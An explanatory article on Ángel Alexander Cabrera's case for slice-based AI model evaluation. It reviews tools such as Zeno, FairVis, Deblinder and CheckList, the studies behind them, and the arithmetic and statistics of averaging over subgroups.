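# Ángel Alexander Cabrera's case for evaluating AI models by slices instead of aggregate metrics alone

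## Why Cabrera says one accuracy number is not enough

Ángel Alexander (Alex) Cabrera is a human-computer interaction researcher who did his doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon University and led the team behind Zeno, a tool for evaluating AI models. He also spent time at Apple, Microsoft Research and Google, according to the speaker notes to Cabrera and Becker (2023), *Authoring Interactive, Shareable AI Evaluation Reports with Zeno*. With different co-authors, Cabrera has argued that a model can score well overall and still fail badly on particular kinds of input, and that people who know how the model will be used should find those kinds of input and measure the model's performance on each separately.

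One of Zeno's demonstrations runs two transcription models on the Speech Accent Archive, a collection of 2,140 samples of spoken English from 177 countries, and computes each model's word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong. It then breaks that rate down by speakers' continent and the age at which they learned English, which can reveal differences that the overall rate doesn't show. In a profile by the Mozilla Foundation, which funded Zeno in 2023, Cabrera rejected the habit of "just calculating one number for accuracy and calling it a day". Cabrera said a company about to launch a voice app in several parts of the world might look at the breakdown and decide to collect more training data from people with other accents, or to find better ways of handling transcription errors.

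The profile gives no error rates, so the demonstration illustrates the method but doesn't show how large the gaps are. There is other evidence of such gaps. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a set of speech recognition tests for African-accented English, cites an audit of speakers from 171 birth countries in which error rates were highest for sub-Saharan participants.

### Terms

Developers usually evaluate a model by comparing its outputs with the right answers on a *test set*, a group of examples the model never saw in training. An *aggregate metric* summarizes the model's performance on the whole set in one number. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the simplest. The F1 score, also common, combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the model flags).

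A *slice*, or subgroup, is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as quiet recordings or recordings of speakers who learned English as adults. Defining a slice requires *metadata*, which are attributes of each item that someone has recorded, such as the speaker's birthplace, or that a program can compute, such as loudness.

Every model makes scattered mistakes. A *systematic failure* is a group of inputs that share a meaningful feature and that the model gets wrong significantly more often than the data overall. *Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives as a classic example Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that facial classification models did significantly worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Behavioral evaluation* means looking for such failures by comparing a model's outputs on specific types of input with what it should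 do on them. For instance, someone building a model that labels the tone of a text might check that it handles double negatives and that its answer stays the same when the gender of the person in the text changes.

### The arithmetic of an average

If the slices do not overlap and together cover the test set, then

overall accuracy = sum of (slice share × slice accuracy)

where a slice's share is the fraction of test items that fall in it. Each slice counts in proportion to its size, so a small one hardly counts at all. Here is an invented example with two models and two slices.

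| | Share of inputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large slice | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| Small slice | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 90.3% | 91.2% |

Model B gets every input in the small slice wrong, yet its overall accuracy is 0.9 points higher. Its two-point lead on the large slice adds 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points overall, while its twenty-point deficit on the small slice subtracts only 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. Anyone who goes by overall accuracy will pick the model that always fails on a slice containing one input in twenty. That may be a good choice if the slice is misspelled film titles in a search box, but it is hard to defend if the slice is callers with a certain accent on an emergency line. Nobody could tell which case applies from the overall figures of 90.3 and 91.2.

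The shares come from the test set, which may not resemble a product's users. If the small slice made up 20% of real traffic, Model A would get 79.2% of inputs right and Model B 76.8%. Model A overtakes Model B once the small slice passes one eleventh of the traffic, or about 9%.

Other aggregate metrics work similarly but weight the slices differently. A test set's F1 score, for example, is a weighted average of its slices' F1 scores, with each slice's weight depending on how many real cases it contains and how many items the model flags in it. A slice with few real cases and few flagged items therefore has little weight, even if it contains many items.

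In one audit that Cabrera and colleagues describe, much like the invented example, a researcher examined a model that looks for lesions in small patches of mammograms, using a dataset of 6,635 images. The researcher had until then relied entirely on aggregate metrics, and the model's 80% accuracy seemed reasonable. After computing dozens of properties of the images and filtering by them, the researcher found that the model did significantly worse on denser breast tissue, which is also harder for human radiologists. The model's training data also included many patches of plain background with no breast in them, which affected the aggregate metrics too, so part of the 80% probably had little to do with finding cancer.

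### What 18 practitioners described

To learn what happens in practice, Cabrera and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners. The term covers anyone who builds, deploys or audits a model, including domain experts and designers who do not program. The researchers found the first participants through posts on Reddit, LinkedIn and Discord and contacts at technology companies, and the rest through snowball sampling, in which participants refer researchers to other people. The group included a master's student, many data scientists and the heads of some small companies, in fields from chatbots to epidemiology. Each interview was an hour-long video call and paid $20. Two researchers sorted the responses into themes, revised the themes after each interview, and stopped recruiting when the last few interviews produced no new ones.

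All 18 work to improve aggregate metrics when they develop a model, and they all also check their models on real use cases. A chatbot engineer said that a model can score very well on the data used to train it, but that in the finished product "it doesn't work nearly as well". A data scientist in search and recommendation evaluates a text model separately for each client, after finding that it did worse on kinds of data missing from its training, such as healthcare notes.

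Eleven participants write their own inputs to probe for failures. The technical chief of a speech-training company, for example, feeds the team's own recordings to several transcription services and compares the transcripts. Ten build test sets to see how common a suspected failure is. One voice-assistant team keeps sets of common typing mistakes paired with valid outputs and checks them before each release. The remaining eight do no such analysis, but all would like to do more detailed testing. No participant uses a standard framework for this work, mainly because existing tools do not fit their data or models. Those who do the analysis write their own scripts and web pages.

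The first count probably includes informal checks, such as reading a handful of outputs, while the second covers tests of whole groups of inputs. That would explain how everyone checks real use cases yet eight people do no behavioral analysis. If so, nearly half the participants already doubted that the average was enough but had only spot checks to supplement it.

Fourteen participants described trouble communicating a model's performance to managers and other stakeholders. In twelve of the teams, customer service staff pass users' complaints to the engineers, who struggle to reproduce them because most are one-off cases or broad descriptions. The speech-training company had to switch from Google's transcription service to Amazon's after an update, because Google's no longer picked up filler words such as "um". The update was a serious failure for a product that depended on those words,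 although many users would consider it an improvement. An overall word error rate might not have revealed the failure.

The 18 participants answered a post or came through someone's contacts, so they are not a representative sample of the industry. People willing to talk about model evaluation for an hour probably care about it more than most, and the interviewers were looking for the requirements of a tool they would go on to build. Recruiting until no new themes appear is a sensible way to collect a full list of problems, but it doesn't show how common each problem is. Communication trouble came up with 14 of the 18, which is decent evidence that it occurs in quite different companies but poor evidence that 78% of practitioners have it. The interviews also rely on people's accounts of their own work, so they cannot show how often a model's failure on a slice did real damage.

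### What Cabrera and co-authors ask for

Cabrera and colleagues want developers to check specific scenarios "in addition to aggregate metrics" such as accuracy. They compare these metrics to an IQ test, which is rough and imperfect but still measures something.

In *Generative AI Evaluation Platform*, a set of slides for an October 2023 event held by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, Cabrera (2023) called "singular aggregate metrics" insufficient for understanding how generative AI fails. The slides use the example of a model that summarizes text with "76% accuracy". A reader who sees only that figure does not know whether the summaries are grammatical, keep to the facts of the source text, leak sensitive information, or remain correct when the source text is very long.

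Only the question about long texts concerns a slice. The others concern different ways an individual summary can be good or bad, and answering them takes more metrics, however the data is divided. Cabrera made the same kind of point to the Mozilla Foundation about generated images, which may be blurry or have unconvincing fingers. The need for more metrics and the need for slices are separate objections to relying on a single number. Someone could accept either one without the other, and the arithmetic above supports only the need for slices.

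Slice accuracy is itself an average, which limits what it can show. A word error rate for Asia combines speakers from Japan and India, so a company launching in Osaka may find it hardly more useful than the global rate. The company could divide the data further by country or first language, but it would soon run out of recordings. The Speech Accent Archive has about twelve samples per country on average, so one unusual speaker can shift the result considerably. If the company kept dividing until each slice contained one recording, it would be back to spot checks.

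So both sides average, but they disagree about which groups to average over and who should choose them. A developer who reports only overall accuracy has also chosen a group, the whole test set, with whatever mix of people and situations its collectors happened to gather. Cabrera and colleagues concede that in a complex domain there are practically infinite things a model ought to do, too many for anyone to test. They want engineers to choose the important ones with domain experts and designers, and to revise the list as users report problems. Cabrera and co-authors had earlier built FairVis to help people find the groups worth measuring.

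Cabrera made these statements in 2023. Carnegie Mellon University's unsigned project page, *Zeno*, describes the team's aim similarly, as moving beyond both aggregate metrics and spot-checking. Evaluation practice has changed much less than models have since 2023. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that most evaluation still relies on static benchmarks (fixed test sets with published scores) and aggregate scores.

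### Choosing between models

A company that releases one version of a model or buys one service has to rank the candidates somehow, and a table of forty slice scores does not settle the ranking. Single scores make ranking convenient, and *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) lists deployment criteria and procurement guidelines among the areas where static benchmarks guide decisions. One of the interviewees, a senior engineer on a chatbot, described the difficulty of relying on many tests instead. The team's test set grew so large that, when a model had to fail fewer than five tests, "it became super hard to make progress".

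Slice results can still support a single decision. One way is to weight the errors in each slice by how serious they are and add up the results. In the invented example, Model A's errors on the large slice amount to 5.7% of all inputs and its errors on the small slice to 4.0%. For Model B the figures are 3.8% and 5.0%. If all errors are equally serious, Model B has the lower total. If an error on the small slice is more than 1.9 times as serious as one on the large slice, Model A does.

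Another way to choose a model is to set a minimum score for each slice and take the model with the best overall accuracy among those that pass. A minimum of 15% on the small slice rules out Model B. A minimum of 50% rules out both models, so someone has to either release nothing or lower the minimum. The chatbot team had this kind of problem, and it gets worse with each additional slice that has its own minimum.

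Nobody can derive the cost ratio or the minimum from the test data. Both depend on how much it matters that a model fails one group of people rather than another, and a company's managers may disagree with its customers about that. This is a weakness of using slice-based evaluation to make decisions, but overall accuracy has it too. Anyone who ranks models by overall accuracy is deciding that every error matters equally and that the test set has the right mix of inputs, though this decision is easier to overlook because nobody has to write down a number.

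The F1 score has a similar problem. A model with 90% precision and 60% recall has the same F1 score, 72%, as a model with 60% precision and 90% recall. A client who must avoid false alarms needs the first model, while a client who must avoid missing anything needs the second. The data scientist in search and recommendation said the management team often decides based on a high F1 score alone, even though different clients need different trade-offs between precision and recall.

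Cabrera and colleagues offer no formula for weighing slices against each other. They say that deciding whether to release an updated model often requires engineers, managers and customers to discuss whether it is better overall than the one it would replace. These discussions take time and detailed results, and the interviews suggest that big companies can afford the evaluation work far more easily than small ones, which also need it.

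## How people find the slices where a model fails

Before a team can argue about how much a slice matters, someone has to find it, and there are a lot of places to look. Suppose a dataset records three attributes of each person, with two, five and four possible values. A subgroup can fix each attribute at one value or leave it unspecified, which gives 3, 6 and 5 options. The number of subgroups is therefore

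(3 × 6 × 5) − 1 = 89

where the subtracted one is the case with nothing specified, which is the whole dataset. A patient analyst could look through 89. With ten attributes of four values each, there are 5¹⁰ − 1 subgroups, or nearly 9.8 million. In a dataset of 10,000 people, the average subgroup would have about one member.

Checking one attribute at a time is quicker but can miss a failure. In *FairVis*, Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019) give an invented example in which a classifier's accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% on every group defined by a single feature, but as low as 40% on groups defined by two. They call this intersectional bias. The facial classification models that Buolamwini and Gebru tested had the same problem. Sex and skin color each made some difference, but the large gaps appeared only when the researchers combined them.

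### Building and comparing subgroups with FairVis

FairVis is a visual tool for finding such combinations. The user loads a table of people with the model's prediction and the right answer for each, and FairVis draws a histogram of every feature. Ticking "race" and "sex" splits the data into all combinations of the two, while ticking particular values produces a single subgroup. The user picks from ten metrics, such as accuracy or recall. For each metric chosen, FairVis draws a strip that shows every subgroup as a line and marks the dataset's average. A slider hides subgroups with too few members to support any conclusion.

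All this helps people who know which groups to worry about. For those who don't, FairVis also suggests subgroups. Before loading the data, the user runs a script that turns every possible value into its own yes-or-no column and then applies K-means, an algorithm that sorts rows into K clusters of similar rows. The user chooses K. A small K gives large, vague clusters, and a large K gives small, specific ones. A cluster doesn't come with a definition that a person could read, so FairVis builds a description from the entropy of each feature inside the cluster:

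entropy of a feature = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

p(v) is the share of the cluster's members with value v, and the sum runs over all the feature's values. If every member has the same value, the entropy is 0. If 99% of a cluster is male, the entropy of sex is about 0.08 (with logarithms to base 2), compared with 1 for an even split. "Male" therefore goes near the top of the cluster's description. FairVis then computes the model's performance on each cluster and sorts the clusters by the metric the user chooses.

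The clustering groups similar people without using the model's mistakes, so the user can rank the groups by any metric. But a failure spread over several clusters may not stand out in any of them. Slice Finder, an earlier program, instead keeps adding features to a group until the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) is significantly high.

When a model seems to perform poorly on a subgroup, the user can examine the most similar subgroups. To compare two clusters, FairVis sums the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions for each feature, which is zero when the distributions are identical. For subgroups that the user defined, it changes one or two feature values and checks for surprising changes in performance. If the model does much better on a subgroup that differs only in marital status, marital status may well be part of the problem. If it does just as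 badly, the failure may affect a broader group.

Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary data scientist who examines two real datasets. One contains risk scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and records whether police arrested each person again within two years. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people not rearrested whom COMPAS had rated above low risk, is about 29% overall and 43% for African-American men. The rearrest rates also differ, at almost 60% for African-American men and just over 40% for white men. When these base rates differ, no model can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, so the user has to decide which matters most.

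A data scientist who had read the investigation of COMPAS by the news organization ProPublica would have checked African-American defendants without the suggestions. The fifth suggested cluster is less expected. It contains 249 people, mostly white women charged with felonies, and has a false positive rate of 39%.

In the other dataset, a neural network predicts whether people earn less than $50,000 a year, with 85% accuracy overall. The suggested cluster with the lowest accuracy, about 71%, is made up mainly of married women. A related group, married women whom the dataset lists as someone's child, has only 44 members, so each prediction changes the group's accuracy by more than two points.

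These examples demonstrate FairVis but don't test it with users. Cabrera and colleagues left for later work whether the groups it suggests match the ones people find important. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) describes FairVis as a tool for practitioners who already understand where bias might emerge. That description fits the COMPAS example better than the income one, where the user starts with no particular suspicion.

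### From a surprise to a tested belief

FairVis works only on tables whose attributes are already filled in. A photograph has no such columns, so anyone looking for slices also has to come up with the attributes. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) set out to describe how data scientists do this. They treat it as a form of *sensemaking*, the process of organizing a lot of information until one can draw conclusions from it and check them.

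Their framework has four stages: surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. For example, *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) examines a model that captioned pictures of animals and kept mentioning frisbees when the dogs had none. One such caption is a surprise. Collecting similar mistakes and noticing that the dogs are all standing produces a schema, or a way of organizing the examples. A hypothesis might be that the model tends to add a frisbee when a dog is standing. Because that hypothesis may rest on only a few pictures, assessment means running the model on more pictures of standing dogs, and on some of dogs lying down, to see whether the pattern holds.

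Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues used the framework to design AIFinnity, a system for analyzing models that work with images and text. They then asked ten data scientists to think aloud while using it to choose an image captioning model. The system's workflow matched the way participants thought, and they discovered and validated a range of model behaviors. This is encouraging, but people using a system designed around the framework were likely to work in roughly the way the framework describes. Thinking aloud is also better for studying how people reason than for counting the failures they miss.

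### Reports from people who see the failures

With Deblinder, the system in the 2021 paper, developers learn about unexpected failures from other people. Users write *failure reports*, each a sentence or two describing how or why a model went wrong. These resemble bug reports, but a single bug report can be enough to find and fix faulty code. Developers need many failure reports of the same problem, because one wrong answer from a model may be an accident.

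Cabrera and colleagues tried this on a neural network that decides whether someone in a photo is wearing glasses, as a passport kiosk might need to. They trained it on CelebA, a collection of more than 160,000 celebrity portraits, and it was over 99% accurate. They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, showed each one three photos the model had got wrong, and asked why it might have failed. The task paid $1, took about five minutes, and produced 163 reports. For the captioning model, where the mistake is less obvious, they asked how the caption was wrong and collected 55 reports.

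The team already had labeled photos and knew which ones the model had gotten wrong, so the workers only explained these failures. Users of a real product would have to notice and report mistakes themselves, and this experiment does not test whether they would.

Deblinder groups the reports by extracting key phrases and turning each phrase into a list of 300 numbers that reflects how people use its words. It then reduces each list to a point on a two-dimensional map. Phrases with similar meanings, such as "frames" and "rims", appear near each other, and common phrases appear larger. Clicking on a phrase opens the photos and reports behind it. A developer who sees "thin", "transparent" and "rims" close together can gather those reports under a named hypothesis.

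At this point the developer knows that people often blame clear frames, but not how often the model fails on them. The failure rate is

failures on people with clear frames ÷ all people with clear frames

and the reports tell the developer about only the first of these numbers, and incompletely. Thirty reported failures would mean a rate of at least 30% if 100 people with clear frames had used the system. If 10,000 had, thirty failures might be only 0.3%, which could be no worse than the rate for dark frames. The workers' explanations may also be wrong. Cabrera and colleagues point out that the people in clear glasses might all have been wearing them low on the face, and that this was what confused the model.

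Deblinder offers developers two checks. They can search Flickr for new photos of people in clear glasses, run the model on them and mark each answer right or wrong. This lets them calculate an error rate, but it is only a rough guide because it covers only the photos the search returned. They can also edit a photo, for example by darkening the frames, and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, and nothing else in the photo has changed, the frames probably mattered.

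Ten people with at least three years' experience in machine learning tried Deblinder in sessions of up to an hour. Eight were doctoral students and two developers at software companies. Each created and tested two or three hypotheses. Seven people identified thin, clear or missing rims as a problem, five identified dark or tinted lenses, and four identified covered eyes. Each of the other ideas, such as the model confusing eyebrows with frames, came from one or two people.

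Cabrera and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that Deblinder can bring out the most common patterns in a set of reports. That seems right, but all ten participants were looking at the same 163 reports on a map that prints common phrases in larger type, so their agreement is weak evidence of which failures would be most common among real users. One participant did not realize that every report concerned a wrong answer, a misunderstanding that makes it easy to mistake a list of complaints for a failure rate. Three were unsure how specific to be, for instance whether to test "face is obstructed" or hair covering the face.

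The team then checked whether the hypotheses could improve the model. They collected 673 web photos from the most common failure groups, which were people in clear glasses and people with partly covered faces, some wearing glasses and some not. For comparison, they collected 644 ordinary web photos of people with and without glasses. They added each batch to random CelebA subsets of various sizes, retrained the model and measured its F1 score on the test set. For a third version, they added 600 extra CelebA portraits instead.

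The photos from the failure groups gave a higher F1 score than either alternative at almost every training size. The ordinary web photos also beat the extra CelebA portraits, probably because they differed more from the existing training data in quality and pose. So part of the benefit came from using fresh photos, but targeting the failures helped further, since the photos from the failure groups also beat the 644 ordinary ones. The gain shrank as the training set grew, which is not surprising when fewer than 700 photos were added to 40,000 to 70,000 others. Because F1 is an aggregate metric, the experiment shows that the model improved overall, but not how much it improved at recognizing clear frames.

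### Should people lead the search?

The best reason to rely on people is that they can identify failures that nobody has recorded. Cabrera and colleagues give the example of a smartwatch that miscounts steps when its owner runs on a treadmill. A program that searches the columns of the test data will not find this slice if there is no "treadmill" column. If the data has no treadmill runs at all, no search of it will reveal the failure, but a runner who noticed the miscount could still report it.

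People also have ideas that they struggle to turn into slices. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked at the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site where people share evaluations made with Zeno. Almost all the slices came from existing labels or simple code, and the most common used the text's subject area and length. But of 41 tests that other researchers had written by hand for language models, 32 would be hard to program as slices. One of these 32 checked whether a model gave the author's own sentiment more weight than other people's. ZenoHub users may have cared about such things too, but text length is much easier to compute.

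Relying on people alone to find these slices has several problems. Cabrera and colleagues turned to a crowd because developers have blind spots, but a crowd can have its own. Deblinder also risks confirmation bias, because the developer who proposes a hypothesis also chooses the search terms, picks the photos and marks the answers. Cabrera and colleagues accept that more ways of checking would help. The work is also slow, and in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) complain that audits of this kind, including those using Cabrera's tools, depend on "highly variable human creativity" and a lot of unpaid or underpaid labor.

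Hardly anyone can look at a stream of financial data or a raw signal and say why a model misread it, though most people can tell that a caption is false. Experts can sometimes explain errors that other users can't, as radiologists might with X-rays. One Deblinder participant worked on a product in which several models feed into each other, so even a good report would not show which model was at fault.

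Rastogi and colleagues' tool, AdaTest++, saves people some work by having a language model write most of the test sentences, while people still decide what to ask for and which answers are wrong. A person asks the language model for sentences on a theme, runs them through the model under audit and sorts the results. Experts who tried an early version drew heavily on what they already knew. One remembered research showing that models struggle with negation, and another asked for sarcastic movie reviews. In later sessions, industry practitioners audited OpenAI's GPT-3 and a Microsoft sentiment classifier and found failures on 26 topics, including some that earlier audits had under-reported.

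### What algorithms still need from people

Slice Finder (2019) can only combine columns that already exist in the data, so somebody must have recorded the right attributes. Domino (2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space where similar things are close together. Domino groups similar examples that the model being evaluated gets wrong in similar ways, then retrieves a phrase that fits each group. People still have to provide correct labels and decide whether the phrase describes a real problem. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that such phrases come from a separate model unconnected to the one being evaluated, so they can be plausible but wrong.

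With SemSlicer, a system built by Yang and colleagues, the user types a criterion such as "Muslim", and a language model turns it into a yes-or-no question and applies it to every text in the dataset. SemSlicer can catch a comment that attacks Muslims by talking about Saudi Arabia, which a simple search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss. Yang and colleagues report that it produces accurate slices at low cost and reliably identifies ones where a model underperforms. It removes much of the labor of testing an idea, but the user has to suspect a problem with comments about Muslims before typing the word, so it doesn't help people find problems they haven't thought of.

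CB-SLICE automates more of the search for failures. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photo of a skin lesion, and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts alone. For each case the model got wrong, CB-SLICE switches each concept between absent and present, one at a time, and measures how much the prediction changes. It keeps the most influential concepts, clusters the wrong cases by the model's scores for those concepts, and labels each cluster with the concepts that best explain which cases are in it. It ranks the clusters so people can start with the most informative.

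Konforti and colleagues found that CB-SLICE recovered well-known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which most deployed models are not, and a list of concepts supplied by experts or another program. If a failure depends on something missing from the list, such as the make of the camera, CB-SLICE will not correctly identify the cause. Because the clusters contain only errors, someone has to count the correct cases with the same concepts to get a failure rate, as with Deblinder's reports. The benchmarks test whether a method recovers biases that people had already identified, so they are weaker evidence that it would find ones nobody has thought of.

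The Deblinder and CB-SLICE experiments used different models and measured different things, so comparing them cannot show whether people or algorithms find more failures. The case for relying on people is much stronger for deciding which attributes are worth recording and which failures matter than for searching millions of combinations, where it is weak.

The Mozilla Foundation profile quotes Cabrera as saying that the Zeno team had already built a tool to find high-error groups "without you having to manually click through everything" and planned to add automatic charts of the differences between models. In the October 2023 slides, Cabrera listed automated error discovery among Zeno's features. Of the 18 practitioners Cabrera and colleagues interviewed for Zeno, only two were exploring automated methods, and both still relied mainly on feedback from people.

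## How Zeno and CheckList test for known failures

A developer who suspects that a model mistranscribes quiet speech still has to measure the failure and then check every new version of the model for it. Cabrera and colleagues show how to do both in Zeno through the example of Emma, an imaginary data scientist at a startup whose voice assistant relies on a transcription model.

Emma starts by writing short functions in Python. A *model* function runs the transcription model and returns its transcripts. A *metric* function takes any set of recordings and returns one number, such as the word error rate. Zeno requires both. She can also write a *distill* function, which computes new metadata for every item (here the amplitude, or loudness, of each recording), and a *transform* function, which makes altered copies of the recordings, for example with noise added or the volume turned down.

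Zeno runs the functions and shows the results on a web page, so colleagues who don't program can do the rest. The page has a histogram of loudness next to a grid of recordings and transcripts. When Emma selects the quiet end of the histogram, Zeno recalculates the metric for only those recordings. The model does significantly worse on them, so she saves the selection as a slice. She also switches on the added noise, sees the error rate rise, and trains several new models on new and altered recordings.

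The new models handle noise better, but their accuracy on quiet speech has been falling from version to version. Emma therefore adds slices for several loudness levels to a report and gives each one a *behavioral unit test*, which checks that a metric is within an expected range. Here, accuracy must be over 65%. Zeno highlights failing models in red and shows how many tests the newest model failed.

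Zeno also looks for gradual declines by fitting a straight line to each slice's results:

accuracy ≈ a + b × version number

If b is significantly below zero, Zeno shows a downward arrow next to the slice. The arrow can reveal a slide from 90% to 70% that never fails Emma's test, but it can miss a sudden collapse. If five versions score 70%, 74%, 78%, 82% and 60%, the line falls by only 1.2 points per version, which is far from significant when the results are so scattered. The unit test would catch the drop to 60%, and Zeno has a separate arrow for slices whose results vary a lot.

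### CheckList's grid of tests

Emma needs quiet recordings before she can measure anything. CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models, lets developers write the inputs they need. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed the idea from software engineers, who test what a program does without looking at its code. It won Ribeiro and colleagues the best overall paper award at ACL 2020, a conference on language processing. The lead author, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, later worked with Cabrera on *What Did My AI Learn?*

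In CheckList, the user fills in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, typos or the order of events, and each column is one of three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues used the grid to test several models that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, including Google's commercial model in late 2019.

| Test type | Example | Expected result | Google's failure rate |
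|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I didn't love the food." | Negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Change a place name in a tweet to an airline | Same answer as before | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to such a tweet | Sentiment doesn't become more positive | 34.6% |

CheckList users don't have to write hundreds of sentences by hand. The first example comes from a template with blanks for the negation, the positive verb and the thing. CheckList fills the blanks with every combination of words from lists, and a language model suggests more words for the lists. For the other two types of test, a small program changes existing texts.

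A template can also vary one detail while keeping everything else the same. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model short passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time when the man was.

To see whether CheckList helps people find bugs, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with some experience in natural language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six had no help, six had the list of capabilities, and six had both the list and the templates. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests.

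| Average per person | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the benefit came from the list, which added 3.3 bugs per person. The templates added another 0.7, a small difference between groups of six. Participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, but someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall. The study did not include invariance or directional expectation tests, so it can't show whether those help too.

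Some evidence on these two types of test comes from Microsoft, where Ribeiro worked. The team behind the company's sentiment model spent about five hours with CheckList and thought of roughly 30 tests, half of them of these types. The model already had many customers and its own benchmark for negation, yet the team found many bugs it hadn't known about. Ribeiro and colleagues helped write the code for the tests, so another team might get less done in five hours.

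### Slices and generated inputs

Slices measure a model's performance on data the developer already has, while CheckList tests the model on inputs that someone has written or changed. The results can differ sharply. BERT, one of the sentiment models that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, was 91.5% accurate on the slice of its validation data that contained negation, but it failed 84.8% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The validation data consisted of movie reviews, so the change of subject may explain some of the gap, but a slice as broad as "contains negation" can still hide a failure on one form of negation.

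CheckList's failure rates have a different weakness. They depend on what the tester chose to write. A 76.4% failure rate on one template doesn't mean that Google's customers got wrong answers on 76.4% of their sentences with negation, because few customers may write sentences like the template's. A slice of real traffic would give a better estimate of how often the failure affects them.

Cabrera and colleagues describe CheckList as a metamorphic testing tool. A *metamorphic test* changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For an invariance test, the requirement is

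f(x) = f(t(x))

where f is the model, x is the original input and t is the change. The description fits CheckList's invariance and directional expectation tests but leaves out its minimum functionality tests, which have fixed right answers.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, point out that metamorphic tests are useful when nobody knows the right output. If a sentiment model gives different answers to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", testers can tell something is wrong without labeling either sentence. But a model can pass by making the same mistake twice. A model that transcribes "lights" as "flights" at every volume would pass an invariance test for loudness.

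Zeno's transform function makes such tests possible for sound, images and other data. Emma could turn down the volume of her loud recordings and use a metric function to count how many transcripts change. If many do, loudness is a cause of the errors. The quiet slice can't show this, because people who speak quietly may also be further from the microphone or in noisier rooms. Emma still has good reason to test the quiet slice too, because the altered recordings are less realistic. Turning down a recording also turns down its background noise, whereas a person speaking softly in a busy kitchen competes with noise at full volume.

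### Four people try Zeno

Cabrera and colleagues set up Zeno with four practitioners, using models the practitioners had built or were auditing. One was developing a model that identifies the type of screen in a smartphone screenshot, to help people with visual impairments. This participant had 10,000 test images and had been writing new code for each project to display examples. With Zeno, the participant noticed new failures within seconds of browsing and confirmed that the model did worse on screen types that were rare in the data.

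One participant, a researcher, found that a mammogram model did worse on dense tissue. The participant had started with hardly any metadata because the hospital data was de-identified. Medical imaging researchers recommended a software library that computes properties such as gray levels, and the participant used it to write the distill functions that led to the finding.

Another participant had 11,520 recordings for a model that detects which way a person is speaking, so that the right smart speaker responds. They already knew that the model worked well at up to 3 meters and that its performance dropped sharply at 5. They reproduced that finding much faster with Zeno than they had with their own code, and saw possible causes, such as lower amplitude, in pictures of the sound signals.

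The last participant, who was not a programmer, audited the image generator Stable Diffusion using a collection of 2 million images and their prompts. The participant normally tried one prompt at a time, but could now search the collection and see dozens of results together. Every image found for "scientist" showed a man. This problem appears only across many images and can't be measured as an error rate, since a single picture of a male scientist isn't wrong.

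These four models are quite different, which is good evidence that Zeno can be adapted to many kinds of work. The evidence that it helps people find more failures is weaker. Each session lasted an hour, up to half of which was an interview, and no comparison group spent the same hour with ordinary tools. Participants also already knew or suspected some of the findings. Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that the studies did not thoroughly explore tracking over time, because all four models were at an early stage. So Emma's unit tests and trend arrows, which matter most once a product is in use, are the part of Zeno with the least evidence.

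Cabrera and colleagues wanted longer studies of Zeno, but there was little time to run them on the original version. Its code repository became read-only on October 5, 2023, about six months after the paper appeared, with a notice that it was "no longer actively maintained" and that ZenoHub had replaced it. The last release listed for Zeno's newer Python client, which uploads data to ZenoHub, is from January 3, 2024. Carnegie Mellon's project page still describes Zeno as maintained by the university's researchers, but the client has had no listed release in almost three years, which suggests that work on ZenoHub has stopped too.

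### Small slices and many tests

Emma's unit test compares 65% with the accuracy measured on a slice. What she cares about is the model's true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right over all recordings of that kind. On a small slice the two can easily differ. Suppose the true accuracy is 75% and the slice has 25 recordings. The model needs at least 17 right to pass, and its chance of getting 16 or fewer is

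P(fail) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.75ᵏ × 0.25²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 15%

with the sum running from k = 0 to 16. About one time in seven, then, a model that is comfortably above the threshold fails. With 400 recordings, it would do so less than once in 100,000 times. The opposite mistake is also common. A model whose true accuracy is only 60% passes the 25-recording test about 27% of the time.

More tests mean more false alarms. If a team runs forty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

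1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

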